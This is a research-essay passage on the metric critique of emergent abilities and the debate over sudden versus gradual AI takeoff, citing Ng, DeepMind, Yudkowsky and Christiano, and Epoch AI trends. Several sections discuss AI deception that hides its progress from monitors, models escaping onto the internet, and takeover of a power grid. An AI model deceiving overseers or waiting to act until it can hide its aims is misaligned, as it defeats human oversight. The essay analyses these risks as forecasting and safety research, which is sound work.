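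People had been making this kind of argument with less evidence. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Why I think abrupt AI takeoff* cited BIG-Bench's own paper as suggesting that most discontinuous improvements in language models are measurement issues. The commenter said that grokking, the delayed improvement Steinhardt had used as an example, also looks sudden partly because the published graph has a logarithmic time axis, and that it begins about 3 percent of the way through training. The commenter also argued that human culture explains the human jump. Another reader, who had shared the post's intuition, was probably convinced by the point about culture but unsure about the two on measurement.

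Ng's *Why Science-Fiction Scenarios of AI’s Emergent Behavior Are Likely to Remain Fictional* applies the critique to deception. He explains the mathematics with a "combination lock" metric, which requires a model to get ten independent digits right. He then describes a game of hide-and-seek in which his five-year-old daughter told her little brother to say she was in the bathroom. Ng knew at once that she was somewhere else, because she whispered so loudly and the boy acted so badly. He expects AI to get better at deception gradually too, so that people will catch its early attempts and have time to stop it.

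Ng states most of the fourth premise. His confidence depends on people continuing to monitor AI systems and to red-team them, which means trying to make them misbehave. But he leaves out a premise about time, and he assumes that deception will improve as smoothly as arithmetic did. He also does not discuss a difficulty illustrated by the children's game. Ng could measure his daughter's skill because she was bad at hiding it, but a better deceiver would also be better at hiding its progress. His argument therefore works best for early, clumsy attempts at deception, and developers would have to act on those.

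Schaeffer drew the broadest conclusion. He told Stanford HAI that AGI might still have huge consequences, "but if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming". His co-author Sanmi Koyejo made a narrower claim, telling Quanta Magazine that the transition in models' abilities is "much more predictable than people give it credit for". Schaeffer's remark follows from the paper only if somebody knows what to measure and what score would amount to AGI. He and his colleagues chose their smoother metrics after other researchers had published the jumps. Using those metrics to predict an ability that no model yet has would be a harder test, and passing it would be a much better reason for confidence.

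### Recent versions of the argument

By 2025, the argument from gradual progress often appeared without the metric critique. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of disagreements about AI risk, maps various speakers' chains of reasoning. One chain runs from the claim that AI progress is narrow and gradual, with no visible path to sudden human-level AGI, to the conclusion that an existential catastrophe is neither imminent nor credible. Another runs from the idea that people will develop advanced AI step by step to the conclusion that a sudden, uncontrolled takeover is unlikely. Both chains leave out how long the steps might take.

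In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) argues that smooth scaling laws undermine the idea of an intelligence explosion. He notes that error falls predictably as computing power grows more than a millionfold, with no turning point at which AI starts to accelerate its own development. This is weak evidence against an explosion, because a self-improvement loop like the one Eth and Davidson model doesn't require a break in such a curve. He also calculated the line labeled as observed error on his graph from the growth of computing power and a scaling law, rather than measuring it directly, so it was bound to be smooth.

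El Louadi also points to shrinking gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers many subjects. Scores rose by 16.1 points in 2021 but only 3.6 in 2025, although research spending had increased almost fivefold over a similar period. But scores can't exceed 100 percent, so gains have to shrink as models approach the top. The metric critique applies here too, because the choice of metric can make steady progress look like a slowdown as easily as a jump.

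Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu make a stronger argument in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. They reject the book's sharp distinction between AIs too weak to kill everyone and AIs that could. They argue that most technologies develop incrementally, and that there is a long continuum between a powerless AI and one that could easily take over the world. Their example of something in the middle is Microsoft, which nobody could simply switch off but which could not conquer the world. In their view, people can observe and correct problems while AIs are in that range, as OpenAI did when it made its models more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

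Barnett and colleagues base this on the history of technology and the record of language models, and do not cite the metric critique. Their conclusion still needs the fifth premise. They say that improvement through trial and error should remain possible unless AI goes "instantaneously" from being too weak to resist control to being able to destroy humanity. That standard is too generous, because a three-week transition, though not instantaneous, might give people enough time to notice a serious problem but not enough to fix it.

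Someone can also expect gradual progress and still worry about its speed. *AI can suddenly become dangerous despite gradual progress*, a post from early 2026, attributes to William MacAskill a version of the argument that a takeover with little warning is unlikely because progress has been gradual so far. The post objects that this confuses a smoothly rising quantity, such as intelligence, with the ability people care about, such as whether an AI can outwit them. Its footnote adds that MacAskill accepts that things might move very fast, over months to years.

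In a response to *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MacAskill says he expects "massive acceleration" and considers it the key challenge. His best guess is that once AI fully automates AI research, three to five years of progress at current rates will happen in one year, and he gives much larger software explosions a probability of 10 to 20 percent. He puts the existential risk from AI at 1 to 10 percent. His relative optimism therefore depends partly on his estimate of how fast AI will improve itself, and the metric critique does not help settle that estimate.

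Researchers at Google DeepMind have made the most careful use of the critique. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that general AI capabilities rise fairly smoothly and predictably with computing power, research effort and data. The company's safety plan relies heavily on this assumption. If it is correct, the researchers can test their methods on each generation of models and prepare for the abilities they foresee in the next. Otherwise, they would have to be ready for an arbitrarily capable system at any time, which they consider economically infeasible.

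They can tolerate some jumps, as long as these are not too large, too frequent or too general. A jump is too large if a model goes from completely unable to do a task to doing it reliably. The dangers that concern them most require an AI to carry out complex plans, so a model that succeeds only occasionally would be a smaller threat and would serve as a warning. A jump in one narrow skill is less worrying than a jump in every skill at once, because the AI's other weaknesses would probably hold it back.

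Much of their evidence comes from broad tests. One study they cite predicted total scores on large collections of tasks with errors of up to 20 percentage points, across a tenfold increase in training computation. Another predicted a model's average error on 17 tasks to within one point, using a twentieth of that model's computing power. The first study's margin is wide, since a forecast of 50 percent could mean anything from 30 to 70, but such a forecast would still usually distinguish a hopeless model from a reliable one. The researchers also searched the literature on emergence and found only a few tasks on which models had gone from guessing to more than 90 percent correct in one step. In the two cases they describe, on mathematical word problems and on a test designed to trip up language models, that step involved about ten times as much training computation or more.

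*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites Schaeffer and colleagues as a further reason to think that dramatic jumps are rare, but questions whether their result supports the assumption of continuity at all. People often care about the all-or-nothing outcome, and it is unclear whether a smoother measure can be used to predict it. Researchers may also be able to identify the right smooth measure only in hindsight. The DeepMind researchers still judge the overall evidence for continuity to be relatively robust.

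The researchers do not extend the assumption to calendar time. If AI reaches expert level at AI research, the amount of research could surge, and they see a significant chance that capabilities would then make a large, discontinuous jump over time, even though they would still rise smoothly with research effort. People might have very little time to react, so the researchers expect to need AI's help to speed up safety work as well.

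## The case that the metric critique misses the older idea

Critics have given two replies to the metric critique. One is that Schaeffer and colleagues overstated their result, because some jumps remain however researchers score the answers. The other is that sudden danger would still be possible even if every benchmark jump disappeared, because many dangerous tasks are inherently all-or-nothing. Experiments on language models can test the first reply by checking whether any jumps survive a change of metric, but they cannot show whether a task such as breaking into a power grid is all-or-nothing.

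### Wei's defence of the jumps

Wei and colleagues had already called the choice of metric an incomplete explanation in 2022, partly because of problems that take several steps. All-or-nothing scoring can explain why a model's final answers improve suddenly, but not why the quality of its intermediate steps suddenly rises above chance. They also acknowledged that, although they had found smooth improvement where scores were flat, it had not enabled them to predict the model size at which scores would rise sharply.

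The following year, Wei answered the critics in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. He argued that people often want the exact answer. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and giving partial credit for 37 does little to test whether a model can add. Wei agreed that a smoother measure would be very significant if it could predict exact scores, but he had seen no substantial evidence that one could.

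This argument is about which scores matter and doesn't dispute the finding of Schaeffer and colleagues, but his other examples do. In one BIG-Bench task, models convert phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling. Prediction error on this task is a continuous measure, yet its trend has a large kink. On some other tasks, several metrics that give partial credit rise sharply at the same model size as the exact-match scores.

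Wei also considered whether the jumps come from how researchers draw their graphs. When he replotted the arithmetic scores on a linear scale instead of a logarithmic one, the spike between 7 and 13 billion parameters was still there. He accepted that testing more sizes in between might reveal a smooth climb. But the smaller models' scores would still be flat, so nobody could predict the climb by extrapolating from them.

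Alex Tamkin, a researcher at Anthropic, shared this view. He praised the critique's analysis of multistep tasks but told Quanta Magazine, "We can't say that all of these jumps are a mirage." He thought that discontinuities remained in the literature even for one-step predictions and continuous metrics.

The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* questions some of the critique's statistics. It reports that Schaeffer and colleagues counted a BIG-Bench result as possibly emergent only if its emergence score was above 100. By that rule, even the model family in the earlier example, which jumps from 3 to 60 percent in one step, would not count. This is a fair objection to their count of metrics, but it weakens their conclusion less, because Wei's hand-made list of emergent abilities pointed to the same few metrics without that cut-off.

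The survey also objects that exact arithmetic scores look smooth in one of the critique's graphs partly because the vertical axis is logarithmic. On that axis, a rise from 10 to 100 percent takes up as much space as a rise from 0.1 to 1 percent, so a very large practical improvement can look ordinary.

### Thresholds under smoother scoring

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models by pretraining loss instead of size. Pretraining loss is a model's average error when it predicts the text it trains on. The researchers trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, saved copies throughout training, and gave the copies twelve tests in English and Chinese.

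On eight tests, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, all three models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then they improved gradually. The threshold was about the same for each model size, so it depended on how well a model predicted text, regardless of its number of parameters.

Du and colleagues then rescored two of those four tests, both multiple-choice exams, with continuous metrics. The probability that models assigned to the correct answer had the same threshold. The Brier score started to improve earlier, but this did not mean the models had begun to learn the answers.

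In the version they used, the Brier score adds up the squared errors on all four options, and lower is better. A model that is certain of a randomly chosen option scores 0 when it is right and 2 when it is wrong, averaging 1.5. A model that gives every option a 25 percent chance always scores 0.75. A model can therefore halve its Brier score by becoming less confident, without knowing any more answers. Although an all-or-nothing metric can create a threshold, a smooth curve can also hide one in this way.

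Du and colleagues concluded that continuous metrics cannot remove the tipping point. But past that point, scores rise gradually from the level of guessing rather than jumping. The four tests that share the threshold are also of only two kinds, school and professional exams and mathematical word problems, each in English and Chinese. The shared threshold therefore gives little reason to think that many different abilities appear together.

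Later work disputes how well a model's loss predicts its abilities. The survey describes an experiment by Elhady and colleagues, who trained two copies of Meta's Llama 2 model further on Basque text, one of them with 20 percent English mixed in. The two became almost equally good at predicting Basque. Yet the copy trained with some English improved by eight points on downstream tests between training steps 2,000 and 4,000, while the other never improved sharply. The survey calls this a direct contradiction of Du and colleagues, which is a slight overstatement because their claim was about models trained on the same data. Still, the result means that a developer who changes the training data cannot rely on a loss threshold from an earlier model.

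The survey also reports stronger evidence that some jumps are real. Gu and colleagues trained models on ordinary web text mixed with invented biographies. Until the biographies made up a certain share of the mixture, models learned almost none of the facts in them, even after seeing each biography thousands of times. There was a similar threshold in model size, and both thresholds appeared in prediction error, which is a continuous measure. Gu and colleagues think a model uses its limited capacity wherever that reduces error most, so it learns the biographies only once it is large enough to have capacity to spare.

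*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) proposes that jumps are real but partly due to chance. Researchers usually train only one model of each size. Zhao and colleagues trained hundreds of small models, varying only the random starting values and the order of the training data. They trained the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers.

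At many sizes, the models split into a group that did well and a group that did badly. The share that did well grew gradually with size. A researcher with only one model per size could still see a sudden leap if the smaller model happened to fail and the next one succeeded. The two groups remained distinct when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact scoring with a continuous measure of each answer's worst error.

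They found a similar split in a real language model with half a billion parameters. They reset its last layer at random 80 times and retrained it each time on news and exam questions. Some versions scored near zero, while others did at least as well as guessing. A model three times the size always scored at about the level of guessing or better. The split mostly reflected whether a model had learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, which is very different from learning to do something dangerous. But if very large models also vary like this, a developer could know the odds of a new ability and still not know whether the next training run will produce it.

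Some of the newer evidence points against jumps. According to the survey, Sun and Wang examined two snapshots of a public leaderboard, with 1,186 and 4,569 models, and found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. This is good evidence that the field as a whole has improved gradually, but weaker evidence about any single family of models, because jumps that occurred at different model sizes would blur together in such a large collection.

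Reviewers mostly take a middle position. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) rejects both the view that all emergence is a mirage and the view that none of it is. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports sharp transitions in continuous metrics, in errors on individual examples and in models' internal workings during single training runs. It leaves open which changes in behaviour reflect real changes inside the model.

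*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook-style treatment, recommends that before claiming emergence, researchers try a continuous score, separate easy questions from hard ones, vary the prompts, and look for internal changes that come before the visible jump. Researchers have not looked for such internal changes for most of the 137 abilities in Wei and colleagues' catalogue.

The metric critique probably explains many of the reported jumps, but not all. The remaining jumps involve exam questions, invented biographies and long sums. They give some reason to expect surprises from larger models, but none of them is a jump in a dangerous ability.

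### When every step has to be right

Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), a post on a computer science blog, uses an analogy to explain why some jumps in ability would still matter even if Schaeffer and colleagues were right about every benchmark. As an athlete trains, the height she can jump increases steadily, but her chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle rises sharply. Measuring how high she jumps instead of whether she clears the hurdle makes the curve smooth, but it doesn't change the fact that she can now clear a hurdle she used to hit.

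The post argues that many real tasks are like the hurdle, especially those that involve reasoning, because they require a long series of steps and one mistake can ruin the rest. Consider a task of 1,000 steps, and assume that each step has the same chance of success, that mistakes are independent, and that there is no way to recover from one:

| Chance of getting each step right | Average mistakes in 1,000 steps | Chance of completing the task | Average attempts per success |
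|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 10 | 0.00004 | about 23,000 |
| 0.999 | 1 | 0.37 | 2.7 |
| 0.9999 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 1.1 |

An AI system in the first row almost never completes the task, while one in the last row nearly always does. Schaeffer and colleagues used the same formula, p^L, to explain away benchmark jumps. They could remove a jump in arithmetic scores by giving partial credit, but a system that completes only 990 of the 1,000 steps needed to take over a power grid has still failed to take it over.

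A test of individual steps might barely show the change. On 1,000 questions, the three systems would make about ten mistakes, about one, and usually none. A tester would probably consider the benchmark solved and stop paying attention to it just as the chance of completing the long task was rising from 37 to 90 percent.

How quickly the change happens depends on how fast mistakes become rarer. If the rate of mistakes halved every six months, going from 0.99 to 0.999 would take about 20 months. If a single new model made a tenth as many mistakes as the last, the whole change would happen in one release. The example therefore shows that smooth progress can lead to a real jump in what AI can do, but not that the jump must be quick.

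The result also depends on whether the AI can correct its mistakes and whether it can do every step. If an AI with a reliability of 0.99 per step noticed and repaired nine out of ten of its mistakes, its effective reliability would be 0.999. Its chance of completing a 1,000-step task would rise from 0.00004 to 0.37, even though it was no better at performing any individual step. Learning to check its own work could have a much larger effect than an ordinary improvement in skill. But if the AI can't do one essential step, it will always fail, however reliable it is at the other 999.

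Some dangers do come in degrees. An AI that writes fraudulent emails does more harm as more people believe them, and it never has to get everything right. Failure can also provide a warning. At a reliability of 0.99 per step, an AI attacking a computer network would complete 99 steps on average before its first mistake, and the defenders might notice the failed attempt. Someone using AI to design a weapon in private would be much harder to notice.

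In the LessWrong discussion of the paper by Schaeffer and colleagues, one commenter made a similar point about biology, saying that people might be fine with an AI that can design up to 90 percent of a pathogen, but "very dead at 100%". The commenter still thought the paper was encouraging for people who want to detect dangerous abilities, because a continuous measure might reveal progress towards the complete design.

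### Which point on the curve is dangerous

That progress can serve as a warning only if somebody knows which point on the smooth curve corresponds to the dangerous ability. Another commenter in the same discussion did not know what level of prediction error would allow an AI to rewrite large programs by itself, develop new pathogens or improve its own training process. The commenter therefore did not know what to do with a graph that continued in a straight line.

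The commenter was repeating an older complaint and credited it to Yudkowsky and to Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI. A long passage quoted in the discussion, part of which dates from 2021, describes an imaginary conversation with a forecaster who can extend the line for prediction error as far as anyone likes, but cannot say at what point a model could hack computers and escape onto the internet, or which ability will appear next. According to the passage, the error alone doesn't make it obvious that a model with an error of 0.80 on a standard collection of text will be useful, while one at 0.90 is largely useless.

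Like the paper by Ganguli and colleagues, the passage suggests that a smooth overall curve can hide many separate breakthroughs. If so, its smoothness is not evidence that individual abilities arrive gradually.

Schaeffer and colleagues offered measures that were much closer to particular tasks than overall prediction error is. Critics in the discussion replied that they had chosen these measures after seeing the jumps. A researcher can always straighten a rising curve in hindsight. Suppose that four models, each larger than the last, score 1, 2, 4 and 60 percent. If a researcher relabeled those scores as levels 1, 2, 3 and 4, the graph would become a straight line. But the researcher could not have used that line to predict the jump to 60 percent, and could not use it now to predict what score "level 5" will represent.

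One participant answered that partial credit is not such an arbitrary choice, because someone who had never heard of emergence could easily decide to reward nearly correct answers. Teachers may avoid partial credit mainly because it takes more work and they cannot see the probability a student gives to each answer. The participant also predicted that if researchers kept using token edit distance and the Brier score, they would continue to see smooth progress on most benchmarks. If correct, this prediction would weaken the accusation of hindsight.

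A critic later asked what these measures had successfully predicted in two and a half years, which is the right test. Researchers can choose a partial-credit measure before they train the next model, write down a forecast, and see whether it comes true. Even if the curve stays smooth, they would also have to show that a certain value on it predicts success at the complete task.

*Emergent abilities and grokking* also points out that people may not know how to divide a complex task into simpler parts until they have solved it. A tester can count correct steps in a known method of attack, but an AI might find a method with different steps. Even a perfect forecast of a model's overall error might not reveal which tasks the model could do that one trained with a tenth of the computation could not.

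### How well forecasts work

Researchers have since tried to predict benchmark scores from smaller models, with mixed results. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. Scores improved smoothly and predictably as prediction error fell on only 18 of them, or 39 percent. On others, scores were noisy, showed no trend, got worse or improved suddenly.

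The trends also depended on experimental details. On a test of common-sense questions, scores rose and fell in one study but followed a clean trend in another, which used different models and a different number of answer choices. Lourie and colleagues suggest that better methods may eventually solve such problems. Their result is evidence that forecasting was unreliable. It does not show that 61 percent of abilities appear suddenly, because most kinds of irregularity they describe are not jumps.

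Five months later, researchers at Apple reported much better forecasts. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on twelve benchmarks. They described the scores with a simple formula:

−log Q = A / C^α

Here Q is the share of correct answers (adjusted for guessing where necessary), C is training computation, and A and α are numbers fitted to each benchmark. This equation has the same form as the one behind the metric critique, but it applies to whole answers instead of single tokens. It can produce an S-shaped curve, so scores may rise steeply and still be predictable.

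Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula to smaller training runs and used it to predict runs with up to 6.7 times as much computation. The average error was about two percentage points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on mathematical word problems. Predicting scores directly often worked better than first predicting a smoother quantity, such as prediction error, and converting it into a score. Wei had asked whether smooth substitutes could predict exact scores, but on these benchmarks researchers could predict the scores without them.

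However, Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula only to runs that scored at least five points above guessing, because lower scores were too noisy. They could therefore predict how quickly an ability would improve after it became visible, but the original puzzle was how to predict an ability before it became visible. Their success is more reassuring about models that already do a task badly than about models that seem unable to do it.

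*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes another improvement in forecasting, a neural network that learns from many models' past scores and their errors on individual tokens. Its forecasts were off by an average of 1.99 percentage points on 66 tasks, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped formula. It also worked on model families and tasks that were not in its training data. But it too uses a model's earlier scores, which may contain little information if they have all been close to chance.

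The survey describes several methods aimed at this earlier stage:

- **Repeated attempts.** Hu and colleagues let a model try a problem many times, so that they could detect very low rates of success. They tested the method only on models with up to 2.4 billion parameters.
- **Extra training.** Snell and colleagues trained small models specifically on a task, which made the ability appear at a smaller size than usual. From the size of this shift, they could predict when ordinary models would acquire it, but only up to about four times the scale of the models they had tested.
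- **Sorting by difficulty.** Wu and Lo found that scores on hard questions could fall and then rise while scores on easy ones rose and then fell. The two trends cancelled out, so the average looked flat until both improved together. Forecasting them separately worked better than fitting a single S-shaped curve.
- **A theory of the threshold.** Gu and colleagues' account of limited capacity predicts how common a fact must be in the training data before a model of a given size will learn it. The prediction also held for real facts from Wikipedia.

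The last method, repeated attempts, shows that an ability can appear sharply and still be predictable. In principle, it could be used on the 1,000-step task. An AI with a reliability of 0.99 per step would succeed about once in 23,000 attempts, so a tester could detect the ability long before it became dependable. This would be practical only if attempts used few resources and were safe and easy to check, and few people would want to run thousands of realistic attempts to build a weapon.

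These results partly support the idea that researchers can fix a measure in advance and use it to make forecasts. Once models have begun to succeed on a benchmark, researchers can often predict scores at a few times the computing power they have tested. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) still describes such forecasts as substantially noisier and less reliable than forecasts of prediction error, though better under controlled conditions. None of the forecasts identifies the score at which a model could carry out a dangerous task from start to finish.

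A forecast that is accurate enough for an exam may also be too rough for a long task. If testers forecast that an AI would get each step right 98 percent of the time, and could be off by two percentage points, the true figure could be anywhere from 96 to 100 percent. The chance of completing 1,000 steps without a mistake would then be anywhere from almost zero to 100 percent. It would be more useful to forecast the rate of mistakes. If testers predicted one mistake per 1,000 steps and were right to within a factor of two, the chance of success would be between 14 and 61 percent. That range is wide, but anywhere within it the AI could complete the task within a few attempts.

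## Whether measured AI progress has broken its trends

Forecasts from small models to large ones don't show how quickly AI improves over time. To find out whether AI has ever improved faster than people could respond, researchers can plot systems' scores by release date, measure how quickly the scores rose, and look for breaks in the trend. This evidence is relevant to sudden gains whether or not emergent abilities are real.

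### Counting a jump in years

AI Impacts measures a discontinuity by how many years ahead of the previous trend it puts progress. For example, if a score has been rising by 10 points a year and stands at 100, the trend predicts 110 a year later. If a new system scores 160 instead, the extra 50 points would have taken five years at the old pace, so the discontinuity is five years. The 2007 jump in chess ratings was also about five years.

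Measuring a jump in years ahead of the trend depends less on the scoring rule than measuring it in points. Stretching the scale changes both the new system's score and the old trend, so the date at which the trend would have reached that score may hardly change. The main weakness is the extrapolation, because a straight line and an accelerating curve can both fit the past but reach the new score in different years. AI Impacts relies on judgment to choose between them.

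The group calls the base rate of large discontinuities extremely low because it had verified only about five advances worth more than ten years of progress. But the rate also depends on how many trends the group considered, which could be a hundred or thousands because its search was unfinished. The forecaster Nuño Sempere instead went through a sample of 50 technologies and got a higher rate.

Part of the difference may come from what counts as a jump. AI Impacts leaves out measures that start from zero. For example, the number of Xootr scooters went from zero to one on the first day of production, which would count as infinitely many years of progress, and lists of inventions contain many such cases. AI Impacts argues that these jumps rarely matter, because an important new thing should also cause a jump in some broader measure that people were already improving, such as the ability to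 turn resources into profit.

AI Impacts also said it would expect more discontinuities around AGI if it found a substantial one in recent AI progress, on a measure that people had already been working to improve. It had heard AlphaZero proposed as a candidate but had not investigated.

### What Yudkowsky and Christiano expected

When Yudkowsky and Christiano debated takeoff in 2021, Christiano still expected the economy to double in four years before it doubled in one. Yudkowsky mainly expected it to keep growing at about 5 percent a year until AI killed everyone. He thought regulation would keep early AI from transforming the economy. He also thought a small gain in ability could cause a large change in behaviour, because an AI that could hide 95 percent of what it was doing would wait to act until it could hide all of it.

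Christiano summed up the disagreement as "innovation" versus "industry". He expected AI to develop like semiconductors, cars or solar panels, where many well-funded competitors make small improvements. Yudkowsky pointed to the Wright brothers, whose earlier prototypes were not simply slower versions of their first powered aeroplane.

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* notes that Christiano expected steady growth and Yudkowsky expected steady growth followed by sudden death, so their predictions look the same until the end. Years of smooth progress are therefore only weak evidence against Yudkowsky.

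Christiano said that a big application of AI would seriously challenge his view if it came from a clever insight in a field where few people were working. In November 2021, Yudkowsky suggested EfficientZero as a candidate, a program that had learned Atari games from about two hours of play. Gwern guessed that it needed roughly a quarter as much experience as its predecessor. Christiano replied that the two previous years had brought gains of about fourfold and twofold, so another fourfold gain was not shocking, and that the result had little economic importance. This was a fair answer, but it also shows how hard it was to find a test that both men would accept.

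### AlphaGo and GPT-3

They had the same trouble with Go. Christiano started from the record of earlier programs, which had improved by about one stone (a unit of handicap) a year since 1980. By 2012 the best programs were strong amateurs. About four years later, the first version of AlphaGo was four or five stones better, and one of those stones came from more computing power during play. By this reckoning, AlphaGo reached the level of the best humans roughly on schedule.

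But its successors kept improving. Christiano put AlphaZero about 3,200 rating points above the 2012 programs, which at the earlier pace of about 200 points a year was 16 years of progress in five. He made some allowance for better hardware and for ratings inflated by self-play, but his best guess was still that AlphaZero was about ten years ahead of trend.

Christiano, the leading defender of gradual progress, estimated that AlphaGo was a jump of about the size that AI Impacts considers rare. He explained it by how little money had gone into Go before DeepMind took it up, which left plenty of room for a well-funded newcomer. This is plausible, but it makes his case for gradual progress depend on how crowded a field is, so it gives no general assurance about AI. Yudkowsky suspected that someone had chosen handicap stones as the scale in hindsight, because they made the advance look predictable.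 Christiano answered that his graph dated from 2014, before AlphaGo.

GPT-3 caused a different kind of disagreement. Matthew Barnett plotted language models' perplexity on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text. Perplexity measures a model's uncertainty about the next word, roughly as the number of equally likely words it is choosing between. GPT-3 was close to the existing trend, perhaps one or two years ahead of it.

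Gwern objected that GPT-3's impact had nothing to do with this number, and that the trend's continuation was itself news because many researchers had expected larger models to stop improving. Gwern described progress as a stack of S-shaped curves. Each method improves quickly and then levels off, so the overall trend continues only if somebody finds the next method in time. Yudkowsky added that even if the world ended, someone might be able to point afterwards to smooth underlying trends.

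Christiano offered to forecast something Yudkowsky did care about, such as the jobs AI would do or the money people would pay for it. He was sceptical of rejecting every available measure without proposing another. Barnett could not name anyone who had predicted in 2018 the particular abilities GPT-3 would have. Both sides had a point, because they were using "sudden" in different senses. GPT-3's abilities were a large surprise, even though the model was a small discontinuity in perplexity.

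### The Olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky eventually agreed to bet on whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students with six problems over two days. Under the terms Christiano (2022) recorded in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, the AI had to be built before the contest and win gold within the normal time limits in one of the years from 2022 to 2025. Christiano gave this a probability of 8 percent and Yudkowsky at least 16 percent.

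If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain one "bit" of credit, because he had given the event twice the probability that Christiano had. If no AI won gold, Christiano would gain only about an eighth of a bit, because his 92 percent probability for that outcome was not much higher than Yudkowsky's 84 percent. Neither outcome could settle the argument, and Christiano wrote that a bigger portfolio of bets would have been better.

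He also said that a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30 to 50 percent, because it would suggest that the pace of AI depends more on engineering effort than on gradual scaling. But he thought the bet offered little evidence about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, since few people had been working on automated proof and there was almost no trend to extrapolate.

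In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced gold-medal performances. The IMO certified only Google's because OpenAI had not entered officially, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025). OpenAI said in a statement quoted in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* that its model had worked under the contestants' rules, in two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or internet access. Those conditions fit the ones Christiano had set beforehand on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. A reader later reported under the original post that the market had resolved to yes, "with Paul confirming", which meant that Yudkowsky had won.

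The result surprised other people less. One early trader bet the market down from 58 percent to 40 in 2022, and even the lower price was far above both men's estimates. Before the 2025 contest, Christiano wrote on the market's page that public progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he had expected. He also admitted that he had at first misjudged the contest itself by overestimating how hard the problems were.

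*We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, argues that the medals did not mark a new capability. It uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. Both AI systems solved the same five problems, which Chen rated between 5 and 25, and neither solved the sixth, rated 50. In 2024, a specialised Google system had already solved a problem rated 40, and in May 2025 a Google language model had solved one rated 30. The essay concludes that the new systems improved on earlier ones mainly in reliability, since each had only one attempt and made no logical errors on the five problems.

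An event that two well-informed people thought unlikely can therefore still come about in small steps. How this one happened also weakens Christiano's reason for considering a hard takeoff more likely. He had worried mainly that a specialised theorem prover might win in a year when the problems suited it. The winners were language models, and older models had come close to the same level when given more computing power per problem.

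### A steeper line since 2024

A single contest is a small sample, so Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score among models that answer without extended reasoning rose by about 6 points a year. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, arrived in September 2024, and the best score has since risen by about 14 points a year.

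The change of method brought a jump as well as a steeper slope. Extending the older trend to April 2025 gives an expected top score of about 136, but OpenAI's o3 scored 147 that month. The difference equals about 20 months of progress at the old pace, which is a discontinuity, but a much smaller one than AlphaZero's. GPT-4.5, the last big model of the older kind, had scored 138 seven weeks earlier, so the old trend was still fairly accurate for the old method. This is close to Gwern's picture of one S-shaped curve taking over from another.

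Once the steeper line was established, the best models stayed near it for almost two years. The last column of this table converts each gap into months at 14 points a year:

| Date | Best score so far | Trend | Ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 142.7 (o1) | 141.0 | 1 month |
| August 2025 | 150.0 (GPT-5) | 150.1 | 0 months |
| November 2025 | 153.1 (Gemini 3 Pro) | 154.1 | −1 month |
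| April 2026 | 161.7 (GPT-5.5 Pro) | 160.1 | 1 month |
| 1 September 2026 | 162.5 (Claude Fable 5, released in June) | 165.2 | −2 months |
| 9 November 2026 | 174 (Claude Fable 5.2) | 167.9 | 5 months |

The last score comes from Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026, and the trend for that date is projected from models released up to June. Epoch AI gave a 90 percent probability that the next record would fall between about 164 and 174. Fable 5.2 is at the top of that range. This is suggestive, but it is only one model, and a typical score has a margin of error of about three points either way.

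The apparent size of the latest jump depends on the starting point. Fable 5.2 was five months ahead of the trend, but the best score at the start of September was below it. Between then and 9 November, the best score rose by 11.5 points, which is nearly ten months of progress at the trend rate, in ten weeks. The rise came in more than one step, since OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 169 in between.

Measuring advances in years of progress also has a weakness. Six points above trend equals five months of progress at the present pace, but it would have equaled almost a year at the pace before reasoning models. As progress speeds up, an advance has to be larger to count as a discontinuity of a given length, but people do not get more time to respond to it. If an advance equals only a short period of progress, that is good evidence against a break in the trend but much weaker evidence that anyone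 has time to prepare.

The source of the advances gives Christiano's side some support. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic set every record since September 2024 in Epoch AI's table. None came from an obscure group with a neglected idea, which is the sort of event he said would challenge his view. But Yudkowsky can point out that reasoning models changed the rate of progress across the field, and that a forecaster who extrapolated the earlier trend would have missed the change.

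Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* gives several possible causes for the acceleration, all of which arrived within a few months. Developers let models use more computing power while answering, trained them more heavily by reward, and had them write out their reasoning. One of the study's four measures, based on WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. WeirdML V2 is a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers had not focused their recent training on such conditions. If so, progress sped up most where developers were aiming for it, as one would expect from Christiano's argument about usefulness.

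### Time horizons and prediction error

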